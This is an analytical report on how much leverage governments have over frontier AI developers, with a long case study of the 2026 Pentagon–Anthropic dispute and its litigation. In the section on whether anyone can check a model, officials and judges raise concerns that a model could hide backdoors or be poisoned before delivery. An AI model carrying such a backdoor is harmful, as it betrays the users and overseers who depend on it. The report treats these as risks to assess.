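# How Much Leverage Governments Have over Frontier AI Developers: the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

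## What leverage is and how it can be estimated

Government leverage over frontier AI developers is the degree to which a state can change what those companies do. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best existing capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the United States or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Governments may want these companies to withhold a dangerous model, submit a new one for official testing, supply the armed forces or remove a harmful feature. To influence them, governments can use formal authority, meaning the powers that a statute, regulation or contract gives them, as well as money, chips and personal connections. None of these guarantees a result, and a company that does what a government wants may have intended to do it anyway.

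Two episodes from 2026 show how poorly the law alone predicts the outcome of a government demand. Early in the year the US Department of War asked Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to allow their use for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic refused and was excluded from new contracts with the department as a result. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, and by the next morning the company had switched both off for everyone. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Fried interprets both disputes as a contest over who holds authority over AI. That may well be right, but it fits both cases equally well, so it cannot explain why Anthropic refused one demand and obeyed the other.

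### Dahl's measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl handled such cases by asking what people would have done otherwise. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he had power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who directs traffic off its usual route does have power, because the drivers would not have turned without him.

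Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Take the probability that someone acts after a demand, and subtract the probability that the same person would have acted with no demand. Applied to a government and a developer:

*leverage = P(firm does x, given that the government demands x) − P(firm does x, given no demand)*

In Dahl's own example, a teacher's power over a student depends on the means the teacher uses. The student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite suggestion leaves that chance unchanged, so by that means the teacher has no power. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99 in a hundred, so by that means the teacher's power is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98.

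The figures in the next table are invented, and serve only to show how the subtraction behaves for a developer facing three different demands.

| Demand (invented figures) | Chance the firm acts if the government asks | Chance it would have acted anyway | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding order to suspend a model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Informal request to delay a launch for testing | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
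| Binding order to build a version without safeguards | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The informal request and the order to build had the same leverage, because each raised the chance that the firm would comply by 25 points. The request raised the chance of a delayed launch from 55% to 80%, and the order raised the chance of building from 5% to 30%. Comparing only the final compliance rates would make the request look much more successful.

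Leverage on this definition runs from −1 to 1, and it is negative when a demand makes compliance less likely. Dahl joked about a son who would have stayed home to mow the lawn if his father had not asked him to. A developer that markets itself as independent might also resist a demand more strongly because a government made it in public.

Dahl also separated the base of power from its means, scope and amount. A president's base in dealing with a senator includes patronage and the veto. The means are what the president does with the base, such as promising a judgeship. The scope is the set of responses the president can bring about, and the amount is the change in their probability. For a government facing an AI company, a statute is part of the base, an order under that statute is a means, and a delayed launch falls within the scope. Dahl argued that base and means help in comparing two parties'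 power only so far as they help predict the responses. A list of a government's legal powers therefore only gives reasons to expect leverage.

Dahl also doubted that anyone could add up power over different things. He could make ten students attend a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought no one could say which had more power unless they were willing to treat the two groups of students, and the two kinds of obedience, as comparable. The same problem arises in comparing a government that can halt a product launch with one that can obtain a model for testing, so an average of the three leverage figures in the table would be meaningless.

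### What power costs, and who carries out the order

A government that could get its way may still decline to try. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, Harsanyi (1962) argued that a measure like Dahl's should also include what it costs one side to acquire or use its power and what it costs the other side to refuse.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government values each outcome in the table at 10 units. It loses 4 units to court fights, lost services and annoyed allies when it issues a binding order, and half a unit when it makes a request. The order to suspend has an expected value of 9 units (0.90 × 10), for a net gain of 5. The request has an expected value of 2.5, for a net gain of 2. The order to build also has an expected value of 2.5, for a net loss of 1.5, so a sensible government never issues it. An observer would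 then find no refusals of such orders on record and might conclude that companies obey them, even though the order would have only a 25% chance of success.

The company compares what it would lose by complying with what it would lose by refusing. If obeying a suspension order would lose it $50 million in sales and defying the order would risk a $1 billion penalty, it obeys. If a military contract is worth $200 million but signing it would drive away staff and customers worth more, it turns the contract down. Neither choice is much evidence of the company's general willingness to obey.

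Harsanyi treated the case where both parties can press each other separately, and used game theory to measure leverage in it. Governments and frontier AI developers are often in this position. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran. Punishing a supplier does more harm to a customer that is using its products at the time.

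A government that can make a decision may still be unable to carry it out. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished despotic power, the range of actions a state's leaders can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state, from infrastructural power, the capacity to reach into society and put decisions into effect. He illustrated despotic power with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded if the victim is at hand. In most historical empires, people out of the ruler's sight were fairly safe. Leaders of a modern democracy have little despotic power but much more infrastructural power, since the tax office can reach every employee.

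Mann combined the two dimensions into four types of state. Feudal states are low on both, and authoritarian states are high on both. Imperial states have despotic power but little reach, while bureaucratic states, among which he put the capitalist democracies, have reach but little despotic power. He added that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant groups. Whether a developer counts as dominant depends on the company and on what the government demands, so a classification of states cannot settle it.

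Much of a government's reach over AI models comes through the companies that supply them. *Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 paper on export controls, notes that when the June order took effect, businesses using the two Anthropic models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on the company that supplied the models. The paper uses this to show how far such a shock travels, and the case also shows that the order worked through Anthropic's own systems. The same kind of order would achieve far less against an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, because anyone can download and run it and no order to the developer can recall the copies.

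Power to stop is the ability to make a developer withhold, withdraw or delay something, while power to compel is the ability to make it build, hand over or change something against its will. Stopping is usually easier, because officials can see within minutes whether a public service is running, and the company needs no skill or goodwill to turn it off. A company ordered to build something can do it late or badly, and often only its own engineers could tell whether the cause was poor work or a hard problem. But a training run inside a company's data centre is hard to see from outside, so an order to halt one may be harder to enforce than an order to hand over a document.

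Governments often compel companies to do something by threatening to stop them from doing something else. A regulator tells a company to change a product or take it off the market, and the company changes it because withdrawing would cost more. The threat fails if the company would rather leave that market, so market size matters a great deal to a government that has no other leverage over the company.

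### Five kinds of evidence

Analysts cannot observe the two probabilities in Dahl's subtraction, so they have to rely on five kinds of evidence: formal authority, ownership, compute dependence, personnel ties and compliance episodes. Only compliance episodes show how a company responded. The other four describe the base of a government's power, meaning the resources it could use to influence a company.

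*Formal authority* shows what a government can order without passing a new law, and the penalty for refusing. Treating it as leverage is a mistake when nobody has ever used the power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks anyone who claims the authority to stop an AI system to show that somebody has used it or tested it under independent observation, and calls an untested authority "a claim, not a fact". The paper mainly addresses AI companies and their supervisors, but the test applies equally well to governments. The opposite mistake is to assume that a power reaches only as far as its past uses. Before 2026, according to Fried, the United States had used its supply-chain designation only for firms it suspected of ties to foreign adversaries, and never for an American company.

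Ownership includes shares, votes, board seats and vetoes over particular decisions. A government that can replace a company's management has a very direct means of getting its way. But a stake may carry no votes, and an owner loses money when it punishes its own company, which raises the cost of using power in Harsanyi's sense. The US government is a small investor in AI. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. Withdrawing the federal research money would have little effect on the leading companies, though the government has other means of influence that these figures don't measure.

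Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Compute dependence is the degree to which a developer needs chips or data centres that a given government can cut off. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an index by the Center for a New American Security which found that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Segal's figures for May 2025 are similar, with the United States holding roughly 75% of the performance of the world's chip clusters and China 15%. A country's share mainly measures its leverage over foreign developers. A government with most of the world's chips on its soil can deny them to a foreign developer with modest harm to itself, but denying them to a leading domestic developer damages an industry in which it wants to lead. A cut-off also does not remove the chips a company already has.

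*Personnel ties* are former officials on a company's payroll, company people in government posts, and membership of a ruling party. Dahl held that power requires some connection between the parties. Personnel ties are good evidence of a connection, but poor evidence of which side influences the other. Dahl described a corporation president whose top officials always agreed at once to his new policies. An investigator then found that the head of the sales department had suggested every one of them to the president beforehand. Similarly, an official who used to work for a developer may give the government influence over the company, or the company influence over the government. Usually the only way to tell is to establish who proposed a policy and when.

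A compliance episode is a documented case in which a government made a demand of a developer and outsiders can observe the response. This evidence comes closest to what Dahl wanted to measure, but it is also the most prone to selection bias, because documented cases may differ systematically from undocumented ones.

### Three ways a compliance record misleads

Governments tend to make demands they expect companies to meet. In another example with invented numbers, a government could make 100 demands of a company. Forty are easy, and the company does what they require 90% of the time if asked and 70% of the time if not. Sixty are hard, and the company does what they require 10% of the time if asked and never otherwise. If the government made all 100 demands, the company would comply with 42 of them (36 easy and 6 hard), a compliance rate of 42%. If it made only the 40 easy demands, the company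 would comply with 36, and the government would report a compliance rate of 90%.

The leverage is smaller still. Of those 36 successes, 28 would have happened without a demand, so the government's demands produced eight. Its leverage is 20 percentage points on the easy demands, 10 on the hard ones and 14 across the whole set. The company's willingness to comply is the same throughout these calculations.

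In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. But they argued that this doesn't show that cooperation is going well, because a high rate of compliance often reflects treaties that require little. High compliance with voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies may likewise reflect undemanding terms.

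Research on economic sanctions found a bias in the opposite direction. Drezner (2003) reasoned in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede when they are threatened. The sanctions that governments impose are therefore largely those where threats have already failed. Nooruddin (2002) tested this link with a statistical model that jointly estimates whether a sanction is imposed and whether it works. He found that the unmeasured factors that make imposition more likely are associated with failure.

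Suppose a government privately threatens 50 companies and 30 give way quietly. The other 20 receive public orders, and five of those obey. Counting only the public orders gives a success rate of 25%, but the true rate is 35 out of 50, or 70%. The direction of the error depends on the source of the record. Lists of voluntary commitments tend to overstate a government's leverage, while lists of court cases and formal orders tend to understate it. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related point about AI oversight, that the number of decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything, is more informative than the number of stops.

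Companies also comply before anyone asks. In AI policy, this anticipatory compliance occurs when a developer delays a launch, or opens a model to official testing, because it expects the government to want this. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the general pattern the rule of anticipated reactions. He cited Sir Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office, who said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Crowe took this as proof that public opinion had little influence. Friedrich answered that officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their next move, and avoided trouble by guessing correctly. He concluded that a single visible reversal is a sign of much unseen influence.

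Dahl's formula misses such cases because it requires the demand to come before the response. It can include them if "would have acted anyway" is read more strictly, as what the company would have done if the government had not cared. In the table above, the company had a 0.55 chance of delaying its launch without a request. Suppose that chance would have been only 0.20 if officials had no interest in a delay. Leverage is then 0.60 instead of 0.25, and more than half of it took effect before officials made any request.

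A company might act cautiously because it is guessing what officials want, but that explanation could fit any cautious act. It needs separate evidence, such as internal messages that mention the government, or changes in behavior at several companies shortly after officials punished one of them.

The remaining error is to credit a government with something the company already wanted. Dahl met this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, using their recorded votes from 1946 to 1954. A senator who influenced no one, but always guessed how the majority would vote and joined it, would have ranked at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. His remedy was to find out what each senator had done before the vote, but he admitted that little such evidence existed.

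There is more evidence of what AI companies would have done without a government's demand. A release schedule or safety policy from before the demand gives one estimate of this baseline. The conduct of a rival that received no demand gives another, though rivals watch each other and may also be anticipating one. A company's behaviour in countries that made no demand helps too, unless the company found it simpler to change its product everywhere at once. Its conduct after a demand lapses is also evidence, but a company that keeps a safeguard may have wanted it anyway or may just have paid for it already.

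The baseline, meaning what a company would have done without government pressure, is sometimes easy to estimate. A company that withdraws a model under protest three days after launching it had almost certainly not planned to do so. In other cases the plausible range is wide, and the estimate should be too. A single episode shows only one outcome, so any probability attached to it is a judgement. Baldwin, writing on world politics, describes a line of work that treats power as a type of causation. Dahl avoided equating the two because he expected philosophical problems. Estimates of leverage face such problems anyway, because nobody can observe the baseline.

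### Published attempts to classify the relationship

Several researchers have tried to sort or score relations between states and AI companies. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) sorts them into four types: companies undermining state power, companies reinforcing it, states undermining company power, and states reinforcing it. For each type, it lists political, economic and technical mechanisms. For instance, states can restrict a company's access to chips or cut it off from publicly backed electricity grids, and companies can threaten to move abroad. The paper illustrates each type with one case study, drawing on the United States, the European Union, China and Russia.

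The grid corrects the habit of treating every dealing between a state and a company as a fight. It has no scores or probabilities, and Singh and Reuel acknowledge that their evidence is narrow and that it is hard to tell whether companies undermine states on purpose. Its most serious limit for measuring leverage is that they chose to leave out interactions in which neither side affects the other, which are the cases where Dahl's subtraction gives zero. Without these cases, a reader can learn how governments affect companies but not how often governments try and fail. The grid also counts compliance with regulation as companies reinforcing state power, whether or not the regulation changed anything.

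Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, uses Mann's idea of infrastructural power to identify four capacities that competition over AI pushes states to build: extracting resources, coercing, delivering public goods, and gathering information. The study compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using official speeches, national strategies and new institutions since 2017. Wang chose these countries because all four had strengthened their capacity, which suits the search for a common cause but leaves no case of failure for comparison. Strategy documents show what governments intend to do, but Wang does not set out to measure whether they would change what a particular company does.

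The largest effort is the dataset in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). The team ran monthly Google searches on 36 developers and collected more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They had a language model extract every relationship between two organisations and label it by type, such as investment, ownership, employment, provision of goods or services, regulation or dispute. After filtering, the network held 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. The team checked 50 random entries by hand against the sources and found 45 right in every respect. Four had sources that were no longer available, and one gave the wrong status.

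One ranking from the dataset scores organisations by how far upstream they sit as suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC has the highest score, at 1.60, and the United States has the lowest, at −0.79. US federal agencies score −0.70 and the US military −0.67. The ranking counts only provision, so a low score means that a government buys more than it supplies. It leaves out the ties that the dataset labels as regulation. A large customer may still have considerable leverage, or, like the Pentagon with Claude, may come to depend on the product.

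A second result shows that a tie can be very different from leverage. When Cen and colleagues grouped organisations by the neighbours they share, US federal agencies landed in a cluster with Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir. The node for the United States as a country landed with DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, probably because reports on export controls keep naming them together. The weight of a tie reflects how many months and in how many ways it appeared in documents, so a widely reported dispute can outweigh a contract that got little coverage. The searches were in English and ran from San Francisco, so they must have missed some Chinese ties, and about 80% of all ties rest on a single document. The network is the best of the three sources for finding ownership, employment and regulatory links to investigate. Like the other two, though, it doesn't measure leverage, because it doesn't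 estimate what a company would have done without the government.

Some judgements of leverage involve no classification. Segal writes that there is little question the Chinese Communist Party is in command of its technology sector, while granting that its interests and the companies' do not always overlap. The claim about command may be true, but it describes who sets the strategy, which is close to Mann's despotic power. Turning it into an estimate of leverage would require cases in which a Chinese developer wanted one thing and the Party another.

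### The episode record

An episode record lists facts about one compliance episode under eight fixed headings. Using the same headings every time makes it harder to remember only the dramatic parts of a dispute, and each heading addresses one of the problems above.

| Entry | What goes in it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Exactly what the government wanted, and whether it meant stopping or compelling | Which cases are comparable |
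| Instrument | Statute, contract, public threat or private request | Which means produced the effect |
| What the firm would have done anyway | Earlier plans, conduct of rivals and conduct in other countries | The number to subtract |
| Response | Full compliance, partial compliance, a substitute offer or refusal | The number to subtract from |
| Speed | Time from the demand to the response | Whether the firm saw room to bargain |
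| Cost to each side | Lost sales, contracts, services, staff or allies | Harsanyi's two costs |
| Reversal | Whether the government backed down or the firm went back to its old conduct | Whether the effect lasted |
| Court test | Any ruling, and whether it was interim or final | Whether the formal authority holds |

It is easy to read too much into some entries. A company that complies within hours may be facing an overwhelming threat or a demand that costs it almost nothing, and only the cost entry can distinguish the two. An interim court ruling often depends on which side would suffer more while the case continues, and may not settle whether the order is legal. A government that lifts an order after a few weeks may have backed down or may have got what it wanted.

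The two Anthropic disputes differ in their first two entries, the type of demand and the instrument. The Pentagon wanted the company to permit something, and pressed for it in a contract negotiation before turning to penalties. The June demand was a binding order to withdraw something. Because both factors changed, comparing the two disputes cannot show which one made the difference. Separating them would require a case with a binding order to permit something or a nonbinding request to withdraw something.

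## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

From autumn 2025 the US Department of War, until recently called the Department of Defense, pressed Anthropic to lift every restriction on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic lifted most of them but continued to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The government then threatened to compel the company under a Korean War statute, banned its products across federal agencies, and issued two separate designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the litigation put emails, memos and threats from the dispute on the public record.

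### The demand and the refusal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin in one of Anthropic's two suits, sets out the undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The department cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always contained the two exclusions.

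Only the contract, and any refusals trained into the model, kept the department from using Claude Gov for the excluded purposes. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into it and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The Pentagon was therefore asking for permission rather than a new capability.

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write such a clause into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded draft contract language by email. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably,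 and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflict, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

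Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his officials to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred any firm that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

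### Whether the Defense Production Act could have compelled Anthropic

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, though it was the only measure he named that could even in theory have forced Anthropic to provide an unrestricted Claude. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

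This power probably does not cover a supplier's conditions of use. The Commerce Department's rules on priority orders generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term of sale. The government could have replied that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold it, and that the same rules let Commerce require a supplier to accept an order anyway.

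The government would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude so that it never refused a military task, because Anthropic sold no such product. An order to hand over the model's parameters would have had the least support. The Act's original second title let the government requisition property, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953, so the government would need some other authority to nationalise the company. No court has ruled on any of these uses against an AI developer. By the standard Rosenbacke and colleagues set for stopping powers, the Act's power to compel a developer is still only a claim.

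The government had used the Defense Production Act on AI companies before, but only to obtain information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order under a provision that lets the government collect information about the industrial base. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their training plans, the ownership and protection of the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 before the rule became final. A company can satisfy a reporting rule by sending documents it already has, so the 2023 order is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an order to change its product.

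### Two designations under two statutes

A supply chain designation lets the government keep a supplier out of its systems. The government created these designations for foreign threats. Hegseth used two versions on March 3, and Anthropic received the notices the next day.

The older version is section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Before using it, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The section gives the secretary no authority over other agencies' purchases or defence contractors' unrelated business.

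The newer version, section 4713 of the title on public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of risk covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can act first when it finds an urgent national security need.

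Challenges under the statutes also go to different courts. A company challenging a section 4713 exclusion must petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 has no such channel for this kind of challenge, so a company sues in a federal trial court. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. Its San Francisco suit, before Lin, also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

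| Instrument | What it allows | Use against Anthropic | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing | Choosing suppliers and rejecting their terms | Demand for an "all lawful uses" clause | No court has questioned it |
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first; collecting information | Threat only | Untested |
| Presidential order to agencies | Directing purchases, within constitutional limits | Ban on all use of Claude | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
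| Ban on contractors' commercial activity | Nothing; the government conceded it had no statutory basis | Announced on social media | Struck down |
| Section 3252 | Exclusion from national security systems | Designation of March 3 | Struck down |
| Section 4713 | Exclusion from the department's information systems and contractors' work on them | Designation of March 3 | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

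### The course of the litigation

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The department could still stop buying Claude by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

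On April 8, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, without deciding whether it was legal. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against judicial management of military technology during a war, and favoured the government. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they also acknowledged that the case raised novel and difficult questions, and asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The designation had applied since Anthropic received the notice on March 4, so contractors remained barred from using Claude on Pentagon work despite Lin's ruling against the other designation.

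Anthropic asked the department on April 17 to rescind the designation (MLex, *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*, 2026). The department reaffirmed it on June 3. Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its position, and the court joined the two (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

On August 27 Lin gave summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it the notice that due process requires. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found serious procedural faults. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael,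 who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers failed, as did its claims against several agencies.

A week later, on September 3, Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) presented the post as a response to Lin's judgment. Michael was correct about the law and was not defying the court, because the section 4713 designation was never part of the case before Lin and the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it.

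The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 Act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" only partly explains why the two courts disagreed. Lin found that the March 3 actions she reviewed violated the Constitution, while the appeals court found no constitutional violation in a designation made the same day over the same dispute.

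Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely and counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favored the executive. In the San Francisco case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

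### Who should decide, and whether anyone can check a model

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor taking on essential military work while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure the tool will be available. Michael gave the example of a December 4 meeting at which, he declared, Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions.

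The other argument is that a model can't be inspected like a radio, which engineers can take apart and compare with its design. Nobody can read a model's parameters and list everything it will do. Michael warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao also called the technology a black box, and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

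Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and accepted that the department makes military decisions. It based its limits on what it knew about how its models fail. It also gave evidence that the department and outside cloud companies test each model before use, and that a deployed model does not change. Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the military receives a new version only when the department approves it.

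The government did not rebut this evidence before Lin. Michael had sworn on March 17 that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that theory and argued instead that a future version might be poisoned before delivery. Lin answered that the same is true of any AI supplier. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque models, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

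The government's best argument is that trust matters more with AI than with hardware because testing cannot find everything. Anthropic trains Claude to follow values and had said it considered some lawful military uses wrong. A cautious buyer might expect those views to influence the next model. That is a good reason to find another supplier, and Lin agreed that the department could do so. But it does not explain why the housing finance regulator and the Office of Personnel Management had to stop using Claude, or why a firm with a Pentagon contract should stop using it for unrelated work. The government's conduct also weakens the claim of danger. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

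The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves other contractors in a less certain position than Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's rehearing petition, in which it argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over suppliers even without evidence of bad motive. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Both would benefit from a narrow reading of the statute. Still, because the statute allows a supplier's contract terms and public statements to count as a security risk, any purchasing dispute could lead to the supplier being labelled one.

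### What the dispute cost

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Anthropic would have risked losing little more than that if the Pentagon had simply bought elsewhere. The designations and bans threatened much larger sums because they also affected Anthropic's sales to other companies. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other department-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It prepared these estimates for a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, but the government did not rebut them.

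Actual losses are harder to establish. Before the March injunction, one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. According to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but in the summer the government argued to Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. The government also pointed to reports of Anthropic's growing revenue, which Lin gave little weight because the company had earned the money while her injunction protected it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether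 to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Some losses may therefore still be to come.

The dispute also disrupted the government's work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, the military relied heavily on Claude for targeting in Iran, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. The chief information officer gave military offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove the company's products. Civilian agencies lost access much faster, with several cutting Claude off the same day. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that used it. Trade associations told Lin that their members had to re-engineer products they sell to the government.

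Part of the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and the White House discussed working with Anthropic on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy the model.

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic. Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo to his staff. Hegseth's January policy required an "any lawful use" clause in any such contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted one, perhaps alongside technical safeguards. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

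### How much power to compel the government had

The Pentagon had considerable influence over most of Anthropic's restrictions and very little over two of them. The prospect of business was enough to get Anthropic to agree, in private negotiations, to remove most of its limits, though reports of the dispute concentrate on its refusal to remove the other two. It is uncertain how much of this counts as leverage, because the company had already loosened its terms for national security customers and might have continued to do so anyway.

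It is much clearer what Anthropic would have done about the two exclusions without pressure. It had kept both since it began working with the department, and it said that giving up such limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded. The chance that it would have dropped them in early 2026 without a demand was probably below 5%. It still refused after the threats. One refusal does not prove that the chance of acceptance was zero, and Michael's "very close" email suggests that some compromise was possible. Lin's judgment does not record what the last draft conceded. The pressure probably raised the chance that Anthropic would drop the exclusions by 0 to 20 percentage points, with the lower half of that range more likely.

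The figure is low partly because the measures the government used, such as designation, could exclude Anthropic as a supplier but could not give the government an unrestricted model. The orders that took effect fastest went to federal agencies, which the president already controls. Anthropic did have to keep serving the department during the phase-out, but Amodei had offered to help with a transition before anyone ordered it, so its compliance shows almost no leverage.

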